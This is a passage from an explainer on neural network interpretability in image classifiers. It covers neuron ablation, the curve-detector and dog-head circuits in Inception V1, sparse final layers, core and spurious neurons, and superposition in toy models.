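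For more than half of the neurons in that layer, removing the neuron on its own lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, while no single removal in the three layers examined lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. The largest loss among 365 classes will tend to look dramatic whatever is removed, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues also removed random mixtures of neurons. The worst-hit class generally lost less accuracy when a mixture was removed than when a single neuron was. The network therefore depends partly on the particular axes that its neurons define.

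A neuron's preferences also helped to predict the damage from removing it. Removing neurons with high class selectivity reduced overall accuracy less but harmed the worst-hit class more, so both sides' measurements can be correct. Zhou and Sun's group then trained a simple program to predict which class would suffer most from removing a neuron, using only how well the neuron matched each of Network Dissection's concepts. They trained it on three copies of the network and tested it on two others. It was right 39 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for random guessing, so a neuron's name gives some information about its role.

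Averaging over classes explains less of the CIFAR-10 result. With only ten classes, a network that could no longer recognize one of them would lose up to 10 points of overall accuracy, which should be easy to detect. The negative correlation there may have more to do with the early layers, where most of it arose and where removing neurons generally did more damage.

Training also affects how much a class depends on one neuron. When Zhou and Sun's group applied dropout to the last convolutional layer, removing a neuron did much less damage to the worst-hit classes, and far fewer neurons matched a concept. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar mixture within a single network, where some neurons mattered to most classes, others to a few, and some to none.

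### Removing several neurons together

Even without the waterfall neuron, the network could still recognise some waterfalls. To find out how many neurons a class depends on, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier by how much removing each one harmed recognition of that class. They ranked the neurons on training photographs and tested the removals on different ones, so that quirks of the training photographs could not produce the result.

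For ski resorts, the four most important neurons were the ones matched to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table gives the balanced accuracy for telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would score 50 per cent. It also gives the ordinary accuracy over all 365 scene categories.

| Neurons removed | Ski resorts, balanced accuracy | All scenes, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
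| The 4 most important | 64.0% | |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 others | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network never mistook another scene for a ski resort, these figures would mean that it recognised about 63 per cent of ski resorts with all its neurons, 28 per cent without the four and 7 per cent without the twenty. The decision depended largely, but not entirely, on the four nameable neurons. The last row shows that the twenty neurons were nearly enough by themselves to pick out ski resorts, although with only those neurons the network could recognise hardly any other scenes.

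The other classes behaved the same way. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a class reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average, and removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues conclude that the neurons break the recognition of a scene into simpler problems. The results are good evidence that recognising a class can depend on a small group of neurons, but they don't show that each neuron in the group has a clear meaning. Neurons that were important to only one class, or to none, tended to match concepts less well than those important to many.

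Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, ran a similar test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with ResNet-50. They estimated how much each channel raised or lowered the winning class score for each photograph, instead of ranking channels by removing them one at a time. They then used a small second network to find groups of channels that contributed together. Removing a selected 2 per cent of channels greatly reduced accuracy on the spider class "black widow" and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could classify only the spider accurately.

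Melander and colleagues also had to remove fewer channels to destroy the network's ability to recognise a class when they chose groups of channels by contribution rather than by activation. One reason is that a very active channel can count against a class, which its activation alone doesn't show. The groups were also more closely related to classes than individual channels were, so again the group seems a better unit of explanation than the neuron.

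### What redundancy means for a stripe neuron

Removing neurons one at a time can make what they detect seem much less important than it is. Leavitt and Morcos point out that if several neurons carry the same information, removing any one of them has little effect. In the toy network with two stripe neurons, removing one lowers the zebra probability only from 0.95 to 0.82. Removing both lowers it to 0.5, a drop of 0.45, which is much more than the two separate drops of about 0.13 combined. An experimenter who tested the neurons one by one and counted only wrong answers would conclude that the network doesn't use stripes at all.

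Training with dropout can encourage such duplicates. Morcos and colleagues note that a network can withstand the random loss of neurons during dropout if the information in one neuron is copied to several others.

Removing a stripe neuron may therefore have little effect for at least two reasons. The network may ignore stripes, or other neurons may carry the same information. An experimenter can distinguish the two by removing likely duplicates together and comparing the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size. Zhou and Sun's group did this for scenes. Removing the five most informative neurons for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups made almost no difference.

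If the network has duplicate stripe neurons, no single one is the stripe detector, even if it responds to stripes perfectly. It is one of several neurons that carry information about stripes. Nor is a neuron shown to be the stripe detector if removing it greatly impairs zebra recognition, since removing a neuron for black-and-white coats would impair it just as much.

### Training networks with more or less selective neurons

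Ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective neurons in the first place, because it removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with it. Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by changing the training. An ordinary classifier learns by reducing its loss, and they added a term for the average class selectivity of its neurons:

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

They calculated the selectivity index for each channel, averaged it within each convolutional layer and then averaged the layers. A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. For example, if the classification error is 1.50 and the mean selectivity is 0.35, the loss with α = −1 is 1.85, and training can lower it either by classifying better or by making the neurons less selective. With α = 1 the loss is 1.15, and making the neurons more selective would lower it further. The term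 doesn't apply to the output neurons, which have to be selective for their classes.

Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting. Without the extra term, a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57 per cent. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60 per cent. With α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy.

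Reducing selectivity to two-fifths of its usual level did not affect the accuracy of a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, and reducing it to about a twentieth lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. Even the smallest reward tested significantly lowered the ResNet18's accuracy, and with α = 5 it fell to about 25 per cent.

Penalizing selectivity in single neurons might simply move it into mixtures of neurons, as in the toy network with mixed neurons. Leavitt and Morcos therefore looked for the mixtures with the highest possible class selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, these became less selective as the penalty increased, so the penalty had not simply moved the selectivity into mixtures. In the last two, their selectivity stayed about the same whatever the penalty. This makes sense, since the network has to separate the classes by the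 time it computes the scores.

These experiments show that a classifier can do well without neurons that strongly prefer one class. An ordinary classifier may still use its selective neurons, and the large losses after removing the bed and waterfall neurons suggest that it does. The experiments also don't show that a classifier can do well without neurons for features such as hooves. The penalty would affect a hoof neuron with a selectivity of 0.38 less than a zebra neuron, though a strong penalty would affect both.

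Accuracy on clean photographs is only one measure of performance. Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020) reports that less selective networks were more robust to blur and noise but easier to fool with deliberately altered images. The paper does not settle why networks learn selective neurons if they can do as well without them.

### Changing the picture instead of the neuron

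An experimenter can avoid the unnatural activations that ablation produces by editing the picture instead of the network. *LINE* (2026), which presents a method for naming neurons, uses an image generator to remove the named object from photographs. When the generator removed a volcano or a steam train, the activation of the matching neuron in a ResNet-50 fell almost to zero. This is a stronger test of the name than looking at the photographs that activate the neuron most, because most of the scene stays the same. But it measures the neuron's activation and not the class score, so it tests what the neuron detects and not whether the classifier's decision depends on it.

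Bau and colleagues made changes to a photograph of a ski resort that a person wouldn't notice, but that led the classifier to answer "bedroom". The neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and those for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Over 1,000 altered images, the neurons that changed most were those that mattered most to the original class and the false one. This fits the removal results, although many other neurons also changed.

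In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) studied the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 using StyleGAN-XL, a program that generates an image from a list of numbers. They generated 5,000 images for each of several classes, ran them through the classifier and fitted a linear formula that converts the classifier's activations into the generator's numbers. They could then change one neuron's activation, generate the corresponding image and run it through the classifier to see how the probability of the original class had changed.

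They did this with every neuron for five dog breeds, using 100 images per breed. They counted a neuron as relevant to a breed if it changed the probability by more than 0.15 on average. Some neurons were relevant to only one breed and a few to several. The neuron shared by the most breeds corresponded to visible properties such as color or snout length, and changing it could change the predicted breed. No single neuron had a large effect for the Border Collie.

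Because the classifier receives a complete image, its activations are more natural than when an experimenter fixes one of them at zero. But the new probability depends on everything in that image. If raising one neuron's activation produces a dog with a longer snout, every neuron that responds to snouts can contribute to the change in probability. The result shows that the classifier is sensitive to the property associated with the neuron, but not that it depends on the neuron itself. The generated image may also change in other ways, such as in fur color.

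Wehrheim and colleagues tested only generated images and mostly compared animals with similar bodies. They expect that including more varied classes would shift the emphasis from fine details to large-scale features. Comparing zebras with giraffes might therefore emphasize the animal's overall shape more than its stripes.

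## Tracing how parts add up to a class through the weights

Removing neurons shows which ones a decision depends on, but not how they combine. According to the composition claim, a reader can work out the class from the activations and the weights, as in the toy network, where the zebra score is 2·h1 − h2. To check this in a trained network, researchers examine the weights between neurons they have already named, because a weight of 1.3 from neuron 12 to neuron 85 can't be interpreted without knowing what the neurons respond to. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares the task to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as the machine instructions.

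The most ambitious attempt is a series of studies of Inception V1, in which researchers at OpenAI followed the connections from simple edge detectors up to neurons for dogs' heads and cars. *Zoom In* gives an overview.

### Windows above, wheels below

In a convolutional network, each neuron is a channel with a map of responses, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights instead of a single number. With a 5-by-5 grid, the later neuron's sum at one position includes the earlier neuron's responses at 25 nearby positions, each multiplied by its own weight. A weight's sign shows whether a part counts for or against the later neuron's response, and its place in the grid shows where the part has to be.

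One neuron in the middle layers of Inception V1 responds to cars. It receives input from neurons for windows, wheels and car bodies, and its weights favor windows at the top of the grid and wheels at the bottom. A simplified version illustrates this with invented weights, no car-body input and a grid of three positions.

| Position in the grid | Weight for windows | Weight for wheels |
|---|---|---|
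| Top | 1 | −1 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the window and wheel neurons each output 1 where their part appears and 0 elsewhere, and the car neuron has a bias of −1.

| Picture | From windows | From wheels | Sum with bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car upside down | −1 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| House with windows on two floors | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

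If the weights at the top and bottom were all 1, the upside-down car and the house would activate the neuron as much as the car does. The arrangement of the weights therefore encodes "windows above, wheels below", and anyone who knows the names of the two earlier neurons can use it to predict every row of the table.

The prediction can be only as accurate as the neurons' names. If the "wheel" neuron responds to any dark disc, the weights describe windows above dark discs, and the naming mistake carries into every later step. The path also becomes harder to follow after the car neuron, because the next layer spreads the response to cars over several neurons that mainly respond to other things, such as dogs.

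### Edges into curves

The OpenAI researchers studied curve detectors most closely. These are ten neurons in an early layer of Inception V1 that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds to curves at a particular orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

Curve detectors get their main inputs from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. The weights from a simple curve detector to a later one with the same orientation form a grid, with strong positive weights along the shape of the curve and slightly negative or zero weights around them. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence, at each point along the curve, for a short piece running in the right direction. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. For later detectors with different orientations, the whole pattern of weights rotates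 with the curve.

Even these grids are slightly simplified. Inception V1 computes the connection in two steps with a ReLU between them, but the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring the ReLU.

*Zoom In* gives seven arguments that the neurons really detect curves. Four concern their responses:

- Images synthesised to activate the neurons show curves.
- Photographs that activate them strongly contain curves at the expected orientation.
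- Drawings of curves activate them, while straight lines and sharp corners do not do so strongly.
- When a photograph is rotated, one detector gradually becomes inactive and the detector for the next orientation takes over.

The other three arguments come from the weights. The incoming weights form a sensible method for detecting curves, and the outgoing weights connect to neurons for circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves. The researchers could also build a working curve detector themselves.

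There is much better evidence that strong activity indicates a curve than that curves reliably activate the neuron. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 pictures by hand, without seeing how strongly each activated the curve detector being tested. Pictures that activated it strongly nearly always contained curves. But the neuron was active in only about 11 per cent of cases, and mostly weakly. When the researchers weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55 per cent of the weighted total. Most of the pictures sorted as curves also activated the neuron weakly or not at all. The researchers attribute this partly to labelling errors, since clear curves are rare and even a few errors among the many inactive cases add up.

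The drawings avoid the labelling problem because the experimenter knows exactly which curve each one contains. Some raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. However, barely visible changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

### A detector written by hand

People can easily see a pattern in weights after the fact, so Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested their account by setting the weights of a new network by hand. They worked from their understanding of the method instead of copying the weights from Inception V1. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* describes a small program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. These neurons combine edges into lines, lines into simple curves, and lines and simple curves into the final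 detectors.

The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. An account that left out an essential step would probably have failed this test. The artificial neurons were less reliable when color and texture changed, so the account doesn't cover everything the natural ones do.

The artificial network has about 50,000 weights, but its designers didn't have to work out each one separately, because they could design the detector for one orientation and rotate it to get the others. A neuron for zebras or giraffes has no such symmetry, except between animals facing left and right, so writing one by hand would probably be much harder.

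### Dog heads that face left or right

Inception V1 handles that difference when it detects dogs' heads. *Zoom In* describes two mirrored paths running through several layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each path has negative weights to the other, and a later neuron combines them. The network therefore does more than add up the evidence for eyes, fur and a snout, wherever they are.

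The negative weights do useful work. Let l be the evidence for a head facing left and r the evidence for a head facing right. A simplified version of the circuit is

L = ReLU(l − r)

R = ReLU(r − l)

head = L + R

A clear head facing either way gives 1. A jumble of parts that fits both directions equally well (l = r = 1) gives 0. A neuron that computed l + r would give 2 for the jumble, twice its value for a clear head. The real circuit is less clean, because some connections from the parts to the head neurons bypass the two paths.

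This circuit also includes the closest thing to a neck detector in these studies, a set of neurons for a head with a neck. Their weights make them respond to a head only when it is on the correct side. Olah reports that removing the neuron for a right-facing head and neck made the network misclassify animals facing right. This is a sharper test of the account than ordinary ablation, because the account predicts which pictures of an animal the network should misclassify, not just which class. A classifier that handled giraffes the same way would have separate neurons for necks leaning left and right, and a general neck neuron only where the two paths meet.

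### From a few circuits to a whole network

The OpenAI researchers drew three general claims from such cases and called them deliberately speculative. The first is that networks are made of understandable features, which are directions in activation space and often single neurons. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, which are also understandable. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

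*Zoom In* describes its evidence for universality as anecdotal. It reports curve detectors in AlexNet, Inception V1, VGG19 and a ResNet, and also neurons that respond to a boundary between fine detail and a smooth, often blurred area. Both kinds of neuron belong to early layers, where agreement between networks is least surprising. High correlations between the neurons of two networks, like those that Kapoor and colleagues measured, aren't enough to establish universality. *Zoom In* points out that a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would be highly correlated despite detecting different things. To show that two networks share a circuit, researchers would have to identify the same features over several layers of both networks and find the same pattern of weights connecting those features.

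A more serious objection is that the researchers chose their cases, which cover only part of the network. Olah estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80 per cent coverage in the early layers. Most of the gaps must therefore be in the later layers, where a network would have to combine parts into a zebra. Olah added that nobody yet fully understood any non-trivial neural network.

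Even a circuit with named parts can leave out a lot. The curve detectors have many small weights whose purpose the researchers don't know, and small weights can matter if there are enough of them. Suppose a neuron has five weights of 1 from named neurons and 500 weights of 0.02 from unnamed ones. If all the inputs are equally active, the named neurons contribute 5 and the unnamed ones 10. Real weights can be negative, so the small contributions may partly cancel, but this has to be checked. The hand-written detectors are such a check for curves, because they worked without copying the small weights. *Zoom In* has no comparable reconstruction for the car or the dog head.

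Connections are also harder to interpret when neurons have several unrelated meanings. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

### From the last hidden layer to the class score

The final step is much easier to write down. In a ResNet-50, the last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons, each of which outputs the average of a channel's map. The score for class c is a weighted sum plus a constant:

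score(c) = w(c,1)·h1 + w(c,2)·h2 + … + w(c,2048)·h2048 + b(c)

Here h1 to h2048 are the activations, w(c,j) is the weight from neuron j to class c, and b(c) is the class's bias. No activation function comes between these neurons and the class score, so the formula is exact and each neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight. Averaging the maps removes information about position, so earlier layers must already have detected any spatial relation, such as "windows above wheels".

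A comparison between two classes depends on the difference between their weights. The following invented example gives three neurons' contributions for a photograph of a zebra.

| Neuron | Activation | Weight for zebra | Weight for giraffe | Contribution to zebra | Contribution to giraffe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.9 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.80 | −0.45 | 2.25 |
| Hooves | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.40 | 2.25 | 0.15 |
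| Grassland | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

The hoof neuron contributes most to the zebra score but hardly affects the choice between zebra and giraffe, because it raises both scores almost equally. The stripe neuron accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two scores. The neurons that contribute most to a class's score can therefore differ from the neurons that distinguish it from another class.

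With all 2,048 neurons, the table would be exact but too long for anyone to understand. An ImageNet classifier of this kind has about two million weights in its last layer alone.

### How few neurons per class are enough

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, shortened the formula. They kept the hidden layers of a trained ResNet-50 and replaced only the last layer with one in which most of the weights are zero. To find the new weights, they minimised

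prediction error + λ·[(1 − α)/2 · (sum of squared weights) + α · (sum of absolute weights)]

where λ sets how much the penalty counts and α divides it between the two sums. This method is called the elastic net. Squaring makes the penalty on a small weight tiny (0.01 becomes 0.0001), so there is little reason to remove it. The absolute value keeps the penalty in proportion, which pushes unhelpful weights all the way to zero. Wong and colleagues started with a λ so large that every weight was zero and lowered it gradually. This produced a series of formulas from short to long, and they chose the shortest one whose accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best.

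About 20 to 30 neurons per class were enough, though accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.03 to 72.24 per cent. Wong and colleagues then measured the accuracy of both versions using only the ten neurons with the largest weights, and again using all the others.

| Last layer | All neurons | Only the top ten | Without the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| Sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |

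The original classifier performs nearly as well without its ten largest weights as with only those ten, so reading just the largest weights of an ordinary network gives a poor picture of how it classifies images. In the sparse version, the ten largest weights account for almost all of the classifier's performance.

The sparse layer was also easier for people to use. Crowd workers saw pictures illustrating five of the neurons that a classifier uses for one class, along with their weights but not the class name, and chose which of three photographs fitted best. With the sparse layer, 63 per cent of their choices matched the photograph to which the classifier gave the highest probability for that class. With the original layer, 36 per cent did, and guessing would give 33 per cent. For the class "quill", the pictures suggested that the sparse layer relied on neurons for a feathery texture and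 a glass bottle, which makes sense for a pen that people often photograph next to ink.

Single neurons could also explain many of the sparse classifier's mistakes. For more than 30 per cent of the photographs it got wrong, setting one neuron to zero corrected the answer. Crowd workers who didn't know either class found that neuron's pattern in the photograph about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a random neuron. The classifier had usually given too much weight to something that people could also see.

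The sparse layer is a new classifier built on the original network's neurons. It shows that a few neurons per class can be enough, but the original layer still uses many more for its decisions. When Wong and colleagues edited a chain-link fence into photographs, the sparse classifier's prediction changed to "ballplayer", and adding water could change it to "snorkel". Some of these edits also fooled the original classifier, so the two are related.

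### Core and spurious neurons

The formula for a class can be short and readable but still include things that aren't part of the object, such as a fence for a baseball player. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) sorted the most important last-layer neurons for each class by whether they respond to the object or its surroundings. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, because the neurons of such networks tend to be easier to interpret.

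They defined the importance of neuron j for class i as

importance(i, j) = (mean activation of j over images that the network assigns to i) × w(i,j)

This is the neuron's average contribution to the class score. Five crowd workers judged each of the five highest-ranking neurons for each of 232 ImageNet classes. They saw the five photographs assigned to the class that activated the neuron most, with the active regions highlighted, and versions altered to activate it more. A neuron counted as *core* if most workers placed the highlighted region on the main object, and as *spurious* if most placed it on the background or a separate object.

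Of the 1,160 neuron-class pairs, 1,000 were core and 160 spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious neuron. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the sorting to all 1,000 classes, including zebra, and found 4,370 core and 630 spurious pairs. At least one of the five neurons was spurious for 357 classes, and all five were spurious for 15 classes.

Each label applies to a pair of one neuron and one class, because the same neuron can contribute to several classes. Singla and Feizi found one neuron that was spurious for the hippopotamus, the black swan and the red-breasted merganser (a duck). It ranked first for the hippopotamus and the merganser. People usually photograph all three animals in or near water, so the neuron probably responds to water. A background neuron also ranked among the top five for the sorrel (a horse).

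The large share of core neurons supports the single-neuron explanation, but "core" is a less specific label than "stripes". A neuron for stripes, one for black-and-white coats and one for legs would all be core for zebra, because they all respond to parts of the animal. The label also depended on how Singla and Feizi worded the question. In an early version, they defined a feature as spurious if the object would still be recognisable without it, and workers classified a dog's limbs as spurious. The researchers then changed the criterion to whether the feature is part of the object.

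Ranking neurons by their contribution to one class is also limited, as the hoof neuron in the invented example shows. The top five neurons for zebra could all be core and still reveal little about how the network separates zebras from other hoofed animals. Singla and Feizi found more spurious neurons at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three, so a list of five may also make a class seem less reliant on spurious features than it is.

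### Tracing single neurons in newer networks

Researchers working on language models have recently taken a renewed interest in tracing individual neurons. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, claims that circuits in language models are sparse in the neuron basis, meaning that relatively few neurons account for a given behaviour and researchers can trace it without first replacing the neurons with better-chosen mixtures of them.

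There is some reason to expect the same of image classifiers, since their neurons seem to be more special as axes than those of language models. Melander and colleagues removed 2 per cent of channels from ResNet-50 to disrupt one class, which also fits this expectation, although they chose those channels in groups.

However, a sparse circuit can still be hard to read. Two per cent of a 10,000-neuron network is 200 neurons. A reader would need a reliable name for each one, and an account of the weights between them, before the circuit could explain a zebra the way windows and wheels explain a car.

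## Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

One neuron in Inception V1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* uses it as its example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. The neuron that combines left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads isn't polysemantic, because the pictures it responds to all show dogs' heads.

According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Nguyen and colleagues in 2016 were the first in machine learning to report neurons that respond to unrelated things. The paper adds that neuroscientists usually call this "mixed selectivity".

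*Zoom In* also describes how the layer after the car neuron spreads the response to cars over neurons that mainly detect dogs. The car neuron had already separated cars from dogs, so an inability to tell them apart can't explain the mixing. *Zoom In* suggests that sharing neurons leaves more of them free for important tasks, and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture.

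This way of storing features, called superposition, lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons, as directions that overlap slightly. The car example fits this idea but doesn't establish it, because a layer with neurons to spare could also spread its car feature across neurons that respond to dogs. To show that a shortage of neurons causes the mixing, researchers need a network whose features they can count.

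### A network with more features than neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built such networks by choosing the features themselves. The input x is a list of feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild the original:

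h = Wx

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights with one column per feature, and the column gives the direction in which the layer stores that feature. Wᵀ is the same grid with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each feature's direction, and b is a list of biases. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = sum over all inputs and features of I × (x − x')²

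where x and x' are now the original and rebuilt values of a single feature, and I is that feature's importance. An error on a feature with importance 1 costs ten times as much as the same error on a feature with importance 0.1.

In one experiment, the network had to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, each pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however rarely the features were active.

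Sparse features can share space with little interference because two rare features are seldom active at the same time. But a feature that is much rarer than the others may get less space or none. Elhage and colleagues varied how often one of five features arranged in a pentagon appeared. The other four moved away from it when it became more common and closer to it when it became rarer. When it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) also found that small networks represented frequent features better than rare ones.

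*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) explains how a network divides limited space among features. Features share neurons only if a little more space would reduce the loss equally for each of them. If extra space would reduce the loss more for stripes than for wheels, training can reduce the loss by moving space from wheels to stripes.

### Stripes, necks and wheels in two neurons

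The toy model can store three features in two neurons. Let stripes have the direction (1, 0), long necks (−0.5, 0.87) and wheels (−0.5, −0.87). (The exact value of 0.87 is √3/2.) These directions have length one and are 120 degrees apart, the widest spacing that three directions can have in a plane. The overlap between any two of them, which is the cosine of 120 degrees, is −0.5. With b = 0, the rebuilt value for stripes is therefore

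stripes' = ReLU(stripes − 0.5 × neck − 0.5 × wheels)

and the formulas for necks and wheels have the same form. The table assumes that each feature is either fully present or absent.

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Stripes recovered | Neck recovered | Wheels recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Giraffe | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
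| Zebra and giraffe | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Zebra, giraffe and truck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly. For the zebra, the sums for neck and wheels are both −0.5, and the ReLU replaces them with zero. When stripes and a neck occur together, each lowers the other's sum by 0.5, so the network recovers both at half strength. When all three features occur together, they cancel out, and the layer has the same activations as it would for empty grassland.

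Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur and how important they are. Giving stripes and necks a neuron each and ignoring wheels produces an error of 1 whenever wheels appear. The triangle produces an error of 0.5 when two features appear together (0.25 for each) and 3 when all three do. If the features occur independently and equally often, the average losses are as follows.

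| Chance that each feature is present | Importance of wheels | Loss with wheels ignored | Loss with the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.050 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.500 | 0.563 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 |

Stripes and necks have an importance of 1 throughout. The triangle is much better when all three features are rare and equally important. It is worse when they are common, or when wheels matter so little that storing them isn't worth any damage to stripes and necks.

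A third arrangement gives stripes the direction (1, 0), necks (0, 1) and wheels (0, −1). It makes mistakes only when necks and wheels occur together. If no photograph contains both a giraffe and a vehicle, it recovers all three features exactly, even for a zebra beside a giraffe. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to give opposite directions to features that never occurred together and, where possible, perpendicular directions to features that often did. This fits the *Zoom In* example, since few photographs show a car and a dog's head in the same place.

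In the third arrangement, neuron 1 has a single meaning and neuron 2 has two, so finding one neuron with a single meaning doesn't show that the others in its layer have only one. The sign of neuron 2's output still distinguishes its two features, because one makes it positive and the other negative. A ReLU neuron in a real classifier can't distinguish features this way, because its output is never negative. If it responds to both dogs and cars, the network needs other neurons to distinguish them.

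### From directions to real neurons

The hidden layer of this toy model has no activation function, so its two neurons aren't special axes. Rotating the triangle by 180 degrees leaves every rebuilt value unchanged, but neuron 1 then gives −1 for stripes and 0.5 for both necks and wheels. Neuron 1 would look like a polysemantic neuron for necks and wheels, even though only the choice of axes has changed.

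Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained versions with a ReLU in the hidden layer. In one version, with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when the features were common. As the features became rarer, neurons began to represent several, and at some levels of sparsity the same network contained both kinds of neuron. Another version had to compute the absolute value of 100 features with 40 neurons, so its hidden layer had to compute as well as store its input. The neurons that represented the most important features tended to represent only one feature each.

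Many neurons in that version had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. If a classifier had a neuron like this whose main feature was stripes, nearly all the photographs that activated it most strongly would show stripes, and the other features would appear only among its weaker activations. Superposition would explain why a name based on a neuron's strongest activations can be wrong for its weaker ones.

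Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks. They expect real networks to have the same mixture of single-meaning and polysemantic neurons, but they are much less sure about the triangles and pentagons.

### How many directions fit

With n neurons, at most n directions can all be perpendicular to each other. If they only have to be nearly perpendicular, the number of possible directions grows exponentially with n.

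One way to see this is to construct directions by tossing a coin for each neuron, with heads giving a weight of +1 and tails −1. The overlap between two such directions is

(neurons where the signs agree − neurons where they differ) / n

With two neurons, the overlap can only be −1, 0 or 1. With 2,048 neurons, agreements and differences almost balance, and a typical overlap is about 1/√2048, or 0.022. By a standard inequality in probability theory, the chance of an overlap above 0.2 or below −0.2 is less than 2·e^(−0.02n), which is about 3 in a billion billion for n = 2,048. There are therefore sets of more than 700 million directions in which every pair is between 78 and 102 degrees apart. With 1,024 neurons, the same calculation guarantees only about 28,000 directions.

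These figures are what the geometry allows, but a network can use far fewer directions at once because small overlaps add up. Suppose the network checks for an absent feature while 20 others are active at full strength. If the 20 overlaps have random signs, they partly cancel and add up to about 0.1 (√20 × 0.022). If they all have the same sign, they add up to 0.44. A suitable negative bias can remove either amount and still leave a clear signal for features that are present. With 50 active features, the worst case is 1.1, which is more than a feature that is present would contribute.

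*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves results of this kind for the formula ReLU(WᵀWx + b). It assumes that each feature is either on or off, and examines when the formula can identify exactly which ones are on. For a layer with d neurons and n features, well-spread directions allow about √d active features if recovery has to work for every combination. If the active features are chosen at random and recovery need only succeed with high probability, the number is about d/log n. With 2,048 neurons and 20,000 features, these would be roughly 45 and 200, ignoring constant factors that could change both considerably.

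The theorems show that suitable weights and biases exist, but not that training a classifier produces them. They also don't fully cover features that vary in strength, such as stripes that can be faint or bold.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and experiments, emphasises that how many features a layer can hold depends on how the network reads them back. When two rare features share one dimension, a method with a ReLU can recover almost all of the variation in both as they become rarer, while any purely linear method misses at least half of the variation in each. The survey also reports that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network that can compute every task in the family needs more neurons than a layer that only stores the answers. A classifier has to compute "striped" from edges and then use it to compute "zebra",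 so estimates of its capacity based on storage alone may be too high.

### Other reasons for mixed neurons

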